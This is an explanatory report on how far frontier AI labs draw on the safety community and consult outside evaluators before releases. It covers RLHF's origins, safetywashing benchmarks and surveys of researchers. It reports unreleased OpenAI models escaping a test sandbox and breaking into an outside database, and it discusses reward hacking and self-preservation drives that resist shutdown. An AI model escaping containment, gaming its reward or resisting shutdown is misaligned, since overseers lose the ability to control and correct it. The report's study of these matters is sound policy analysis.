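# How far AI research is independent of the AI safety debate, and who is consulted before a model is released

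## What does the claim say, and what counts as consulting?

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known in the field as frontier labs. Much of their work is capability research, which tries to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. They also employ safety researchers, who try to prevent harm from malicious users, from accidents, and from systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. AI ethics is a neighbouring field, with its own authors and meetings, that studies present harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

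The safety community consists of everyone who works on or argues for reducing AI risk, inside or outside the labs. Its boundaries are vague. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared membership to calling oneself progressive or conservative, because people belong by sharing certain worries, without any formal admission. He thought several people who build AI probably qualify. Many other members work at nonprofits that depend on donations from people close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good and that took up AI risk early. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed this community as "very fringe".

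Many people believe that the labs do their research without input from the safety community and release models without consulting it. The people who make this claim often sympathize with opposite sides.

### Who makes the claim

Some prominent people in AI dismiss fears that it threatens human survival. In an interview reported by Forlini on October 1, 2026, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and was not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun is Meta's former chief AI scientist and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He said many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruists. A week earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called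 fears of an existential threat a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

Both remarks are about the value of the safety debate, not whether it has influenced research. LeCun's own complaint implies that it has at least influenced the labs, since he said that effective altruists inside them suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions.

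Others make the opposite complaint, that labs should listen but do not. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, by Scorah and Petras (April 22, 2026), criticised how Anthropic handled Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Before any public release, Anthropic had turned to 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations to prepare for the security risks. Scorah and Petras praised the warning, but they found no union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation on the list, and wrote that "the people calculating AI's risks in the public interest are not in the room."

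David Robinson made a different complaint from inside a lab. He had helped draft OpenAI's safety rules and overseen the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. When he resigned in October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had included Robinson in its safety work, and he objected to what the company did even with people like him involved.

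### From training to release

Consultation can happen at several points in a model's development and use. A lab trains a model by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Along the way, the lab saves copies, called checkpoints, and tests them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages with different precautions. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside world. During internal deployment, the lab's own staff use the model for real work while the company tests its alignment (whether it does what its makers intend) and watches its behaviour closely. In external deployment, or release, customers or the public can use the model, and the company has to protect against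 misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale.

A lab's safety framework is its published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given level of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes its tests and their results. Some of those results come from red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave to find its faults.

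OpenAI has recently proposed that labs document safety earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, as already used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is building towards that standard.

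Starting early matters because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. That November, an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

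Outsiders see much less of a model's internal use than of its release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs increasingly use very capable models to automate their own research, with limited external oversight. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), public scrutiny after a release often pushes companies to fix problems, but internal use attracts no such scrutiny. A lab could therefore consult everyone before releasing a model it had already used internally for a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, reports that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use.

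### Three claims in one

The common claim combines three statements, and the evidence for one of them says little about the others.

One reading of the claim is that the safety debate contributed no ideas to capability research. Historical evidence would support this if it showed that safety researchers had no part in the methods behind today's models, that capability papers seldom cited safety papers, and that most AI researchers had never encountered the safety arguments. The strict version would be false if safety researchers had developed even one important method for their own purposes that the labs then adopted. The usual candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A weaker version, that the debate contributed little, could survive one such example, and testing it requires measuring how much the two kinds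 of research mix.

Another statement is that the labs do not ask safety people before a release. The relevant evidence is a lab's written procedures, its contracts with testers, and the dates when testers received a model. One well-documented test before a release would refute the claim that this never happens, but it would not show how often it happens or at which labs. Written procedures are weaker evidence than a record of what a lab did, partly because labs rewrite them. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) covered a report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The report concluded that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

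The last statement, that labs do ask for advice but it changes nothing, is the hardest to test. The timing of a release is not enough to settle it, because reviewers may have approved a model that was released on schedule, and a late release may have been delayed for commercial or technical reasons. The best evidence comes from cases where we know what the lab planned before the advice, what the advice was, and whether the lab changed its plan because of it. The public hears about some of these cases more than others. Labs have a reason to publicise the times they held a model back, and people who resign in protest have a reason to publicise the warnings that managers overrode. Nobody has much reason to publicise a fault that a safety team found and engineers fixed within days, although that would also count as advice that changed something.

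Some of these statements can be true of a lab while others are false. A lab that built its products on a method safety researchers invented might consult none of them today, and a lab that has drawn on none of their ideas might still give them a say over its releases. The last two statements cannot both be true of the same people and the same release, because a lab cannot disregard an answer it never asked for, but they can easily be true of different people.

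### Four kinds of safety people

It therefore matters whom a lab asks. Internal safety teams are employees who work to find and reduce the risks of the lab's own models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends what safeguards a model needs. People in these jobs do not all share the worries that outsiders associate with AI safety. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction. Robinson complained that labs lacked ordinary safety engineering. In three and a half years at OpenAI he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of that criticism correct.

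External evaluators are organisations outside the lab that get access to test a model, such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. Since autumn 2026, embedded evaluators have also worked inside labs, with access close to an employee's. The idea spread after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and stronger independent testing, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access too, as Financial Express reported in *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. OpenAI's first arrangements disappointed some researchers. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen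 the relationships over time.

According to a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, the British government set up its AI Security Institute to evaluate frontier models before release and catch dangerous behaviour early. The contributor also complained that companies would not let the government test what they were building.

Safety advocates are outside the labs, have no special access, and press publicly for more caution. Whether this works is disputed. Frazier judged in 2024 that an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development had done nothing to slow it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, by contrast, podcast host Rob Wiblin calls the record of public pressure "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it. He attributes this partly to the many lab employees who want to do the right thing, and partly to companies' fear of losing staff who conclude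 that they work for the bad guys.

People move between these groups. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research organisation from which METR grew, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But labs treat the groups very differently, and can consult one while ignoring another. For Mythos, Anthropic brought in security companies but not the advocates.

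### A scale of involvement

Consulting someone can mean anything from reading an email to accepting a veto. Six degrees of involvement are worth telling apart.

1. Ignored. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives disregarded them in order to meet release deadlines, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, and the models later escaped. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

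2. Heard. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with its teams. The short notice by Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, mentions no power beyond advice.

3. Given access to test. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

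4. Advice put on record. Apollo will publish two reports on what it finds at OpenAI. The company may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Once advice is public, anyone can compare it with what the lab went on to do.

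5. Able to delay. In the summer of 2026 the US government forced OpenAI to put off the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 and to split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

6. Able to block. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of its parent nonprofit, can in principle halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that the committee "supposedly" has this power.

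The word "supposedly" reflects a difficulty at the top of the scale, where a formal power may never be tested. A committee that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to, or may be afraid to. A delay can also look the same as a block while it is happening. In the same summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely to comply with US export controls, and customers got them back several weeks later.

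## Did frontier AI research grow out of the safety debate?

Frontier AI research grew partly out of the safety debate. People who worried about advanced AI helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and safety researchers developed the training method that turned language models into usable assistants. The networks, chips and data that method depends on came mostly from people with other aims.

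### The founders' worries

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and TIME reported in a 2023 profile that he had led the company's technical safety team since the founding. In job interviews he brought up how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do practically any mental task a person can) might arrive, and how dangerous it could be. He said that many people found such talk "completely bonkers" and that he wanted to see how applicants coped with it.

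Hiring people to work on safety was harder. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that DeepMind's first safety hire, around 2013, would only do the job part-time, fearing that dropping capability research would hurt his career. Legg's belief that AGI was coming also had little to do with safety. He formed it around 2001 after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make scalable learning algorithms increasingly valuable, so somebody would find them.

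OpenAI followed in 2015. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed its origins in a 2022 essay. Headlines at the time presented it as Elon Musk's company for stopping AI from destroying the world. Sam Altman, another founder, had said that AI would probably lead to the "end of the world, but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Alexander admitted that he could not fully explain why people with these fears would start a second lab, since doing so probably began a race with DeepMind. Founding statements are weak evidence of motive because they also attract staff and money. Anthropic later raised $580 million, and by Alexander's account most of it came from rationalists (a community, centred on a few blogs, that took up AI risk early) and effective altruists who found its safety pitch convincing.

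The motives behind Anthropic's founding are the most disputed. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* attributes the departure to safety concerns and to older corporate quarrels over power and credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises the same reporting, by Keach Hagey. Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also that Amodei had tried to keep OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, away from the language models and had resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

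Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for The Atlantic's account of the split. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of that account, traces the trouble to 2017, when Brockman and a colleague proposed raising money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments. Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and might lead to human rights atrocities. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project, but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

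Amodei's own explanation in June 2026 was that there is no point arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as quoted in Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*. This does not settle how much was principle and how much rivalry. The two may be impossible to separate, because whether AGI's owner can be trusted is a safety question for someone who expects AGI to be dangerous.

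Before he left OpenAI, Amodei also did a great deal for capability research. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. According to 龙, the essay pushed OpenAI towards large language models, and Amodei's team later worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size. Although the idea that bigger models are smarter is not itself about safety, someone who worried about safety did much to make OpenAI act on it.

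### From video clips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of an idea that moved from safety research into AI products. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg. A system trained on a badly written reward function may score highly by doing something its makers never wanted.

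Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited recent worries about this kind of misalignment as a reason for their work. The six authors included Christiano and Amodei from OpenAI, and Leike and Legg from DeepMind. Their solution was to learn the reward function from people's choices. An agent (the program being trained) moved a simulated robot or played an Atari game. A contractor watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that would predict these choices:

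P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula predicts the contractor will pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the contractor picks B, the adjustment raises B's score and lowers A's. Meanwhile, the agent trains with ordinary reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

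Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward function. They listed a long line of earlier work on learning from preferences and wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make that approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

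Researchers at OpenAI then tried the method on text, first for summaries. In 2022 OpenAI's Alignment team applied it to GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. They trained a version called InstructGPT in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors.

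1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.

2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A reward model learned from the pairs, using the same formula as in 2017.

3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

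The third step can go wrong, because a model that is pushed hard enough towards a high score will find odd answers that the reward model overrates. So the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of step 1:

score = r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_old is the probability that the step 1 model would give this answer, p_new is the probability now, and β sets how heavily drift counts.

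Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It did worse on some reading and translation tests. The team called this drop an alignment tax and largely removed it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

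While training InstructGPT, the team put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. It asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. It is hard to say whether this was safety research or product development. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Every step from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT is therefore on record, and the strict claim that the safety debate contributed no ideas to capability research is false.

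How much credit RLHF deserves is harder to judge, because other researchers were already teaching models to follow instructions using FLAN and T0, two collections of ordinary language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models trained on either collection nearly four times out of five, so the safety team's method was clearly better. But the first of its three steps, imitating good answers, gave a large improvement over GPT-3 by itself. Without safety researchers, the field would probably still have produced chatbots, perhaps worse ones or somewhat later.

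### What came from elsewhere

RLHF shapes a model that already has its knowledge and most of its skill, which come from a much older line of work. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network in the late 1950s. Backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each number in the network contributed to it, became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. In 2012 two of Hinton's students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on video game graphics chips, using part of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Eight Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, while trying to improve machine translation. They published it in June 2017, the same month as the RLHF paper.

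None of this work grew out of fears about advanced AI. Hinton is now among the most prominent people warning about it, but Legg told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought he was "pretty crazy" to expect human-level AI so soon. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, after the main ingredients were in place.

Computing power has probably mattered most to AI capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked a set of base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, by general capability and by the computation used to train them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

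### Does safety work speed up capabilities?

Some people in the safety community see the history of RLHF as a warning. They argue that making models more obedient makes them more useful, and that useful models attract money and competitors, which brings dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published the eleven replies it received in *Anonymous advice*.

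One respondent gave an example in which an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years after AGI arrives before someone makes a fatal mistake. Those 5 years would be enough to solve half of the problem, so the other half would need 10 years of work before AGI arrives. Anything that brings AGI forward reduces the time for that work. Another respondent added that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a deeper problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky.

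There are several replies. That same respondent thought the incentives to do capability research were so strong that people following 80,000 Hours' advice would add little to them. Legg made a similar point when Patel asked about DeepMind's net effect. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," he said, but he added that others are often close to the same good ideas and that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. A third expert argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, and that most people see that understanding as the source of the danger. Another reply is that some safety methods need capable models, for instance methods in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems.

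Much of the disagreement is about whether alignment research needs calendar time or better models to experiment on. People also disagree about what the labs would have done without safety researchers, which nobody can observe. The second reply seems weakest for RLHF. ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into the field, and even a delay of a year or two might have been valuable to people who think time is short.

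### Safetywashing

If safety and capability are hard to tell apart, a lab can present one as the other. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called this safetywashing. They tried to measure how much it could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

The researchers tested 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and took this as each model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then computed the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on each one and their ranking by capabilities score. This correlation is 1 if the two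 rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
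| Overseeing very capable AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench prompts | −0.31 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a lab could improve its score on them just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on others, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues concluded that "safety research" should mean work on goals that can be shown to be separate from general capability. They also criticised treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety work.

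The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA, for example, is a set of very hard science questions, and is on the list because its makers thought it would be useful for experiments on supervising AI. The study also compared finished models with one another, so it does not show whether any particular safety technique made a model more capable. Some alignment researchers would object that these tests would not detect the failures they fear, in which a model keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, writing that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

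Later studies support the warning about benchmarks more than the neat division into halves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

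Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that how closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. One of their tests asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that the model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues had a better sample of 26 models, but their weaker correlations could still shift with a larger one.

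There is also evidence that safety work can achieve things that scale does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If that is right, capability research will not produce safety as a by-product, at least for agents.

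### The fossil fuel community

In the 2022 essay, Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon did fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace did fossil fuel safety, and everyone went to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this, and he found it strange because many people in the field believed that AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it. He asked why they did not treat the labs as environmentalists treat Exxon.

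He answered mainly that a shaming campaign would hurt the companies that can be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hand the lead in the race to Facebook or China. He also thought the labs' safety teams did good work, with generous funding and access to the newest models, and that open hostility would put this at risk and turn ordinary AI researchers against the cause. He called the case for breaking the alliance "pretty slim".

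The argument depends on the friendly labs staying friendly, which Alexander himself doubted. He suspected that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its independence, and he expected Anthropic to end up building what it warned against. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, made a similar complaint in The Atlantic, describing a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but cannot quite bring itself to slow down. Alexander's essay also predates ChatGPT, and the race he hoped cooperation might restrain has since become much faster and more expensive.

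The replies in *Anonymous advice* are divided on whether an individual should take a job at an AI lab. Those in favour mention the skills people learn there and the influence that worried employees can have on colleagues and managers. One respondent would support taking a senior job from which a person could lobby for safety, but opposed junior jobs unless the person took precautions. Another argued that no one should help to publish or show off new capabilities, and that people who need work should find a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research private.

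Several worried more about how the lab would affect a new employee than about the employee's effect on the lab. One had noticed that people at such companies tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that wishful thinking and social pressure were a large part of the reason. Another could imagine someone joining to learn the trade, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the risk was overblown without hearing a good argument for that view. The advice was to keep some friends who still worry about AI and to keep reading the research.

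## What do AI researchers know and think about safety arguments?

A researcher can use RLHF for years without hearing about the safety concerns that led to it. The independence of AI research from the safety debate therefore depends partly on what ordinary researchers have heard of that debate and what they think of it. Several groups have surveyed researchers, but in most of these surveys about nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and most of those who did work at universities, so the percentages are rough.

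### Familiar worries, unfamiliar terms

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how much AI experts know about safety research. P(doom) is slang for the probability someone puts on AI causing a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics, about 18 people worked in industry, and about 10 worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

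Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because they help it achieve that goal. For example, an AI told to maximise a company's profits cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

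Field's figures for instrumental convergence conflict. According to the abstract, 21% of experts had heard of the term. In a later table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the text beside the table gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. These last two figures are consistent and leave about 16% who knew it a little, so the abstract's wording is almost certainly a mistake. At least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more, since the 63% includes people who knew only the name.

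At least one other safety term was better known. Nearly half the respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, though a third knew no more than the name. But 58% knew no more than the name of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. This looks less damning given that about 43% knew no more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory that was on the same list. AI researchers specialise, and many know little about work in neighbouring areas.

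People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own, but fewer knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea. Field asked for their views on nine statements, including this one. The table shows the share who agreed with seven of the nine, and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

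| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
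| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

It is easy to read too much into the 77% in the first row. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. Thinking that researchers should be concerned also doesn't oblige anyone to ask a safety advocate for advice.

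The last row is evidence against the idea that most engineers resent safety work, because respondents from industry were the least likely to call it a waste of time. But 18 people are too few to say much about an industry, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Tools and agents

Field found that certain answers tended to go together, and described two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch off any that misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People with the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, closer to a new species than to software. They expect drives for self-preservation to emerge, and they want more safety research and more caution before anyone deploys AI. Most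 of the links between these beliefs are moderate, so many respondents must hold a mixture of the two outlooks.

Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Some evidence supports this. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, against 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who are both well read and worried. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried.

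In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read before rating the nine statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire. Still, if ignorance were the main reason for doubt, a clear explanation from Russell should probably have changed a few more people's opinions.

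Someone who sees AI models as tools can reasonably think that asking safety advocates to review a release would take time and bring little benefit. On this view, a model does damage when somebody misuses it or when it has a fault, and its owners can switch it off if things go wrong. Security specialists, testers, and customers who know where the model will run are best placed to prevent such damage. Many safety advocates worry about systems that resist correction, which someone with this view does not expect to exist.

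This reasoning does not require ignorance, and it holds if the premise about tools is true. But it does not justify consulting nobody. A tool can be dangerous in the wrong hands or unfair to the people it is used on, so the same engineer should want to hear from security experts and AI ethics researchers. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is a reason for more outside scrutiny of labs. The premise has also become harder to defend since Field's survey. After OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, a believer in the tool outlook could still blame a badly secured product, but could no longer assume that the owners are always in control.

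### Why do some surveys find more worry than others?

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on the risk of human extinction and disasters of similar scale, contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Half of those who answered the question put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Between 37.8% and 51.4% put it at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

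In June and July 2024, a University College London team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 typed answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control had 4.0%, and existential risk had 3.4%.

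Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%. The last two figures add up to 7.4%, but some answers may count in both, such as one about a rogue AI that nobody could stop. The share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI is therefore between 4.0% and 7.4%.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked which worry comes first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, so they can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Another researcher with the same estimate might put extinction first because so much is at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks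 and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. How worried people with such mixed views seem will depend on the question.

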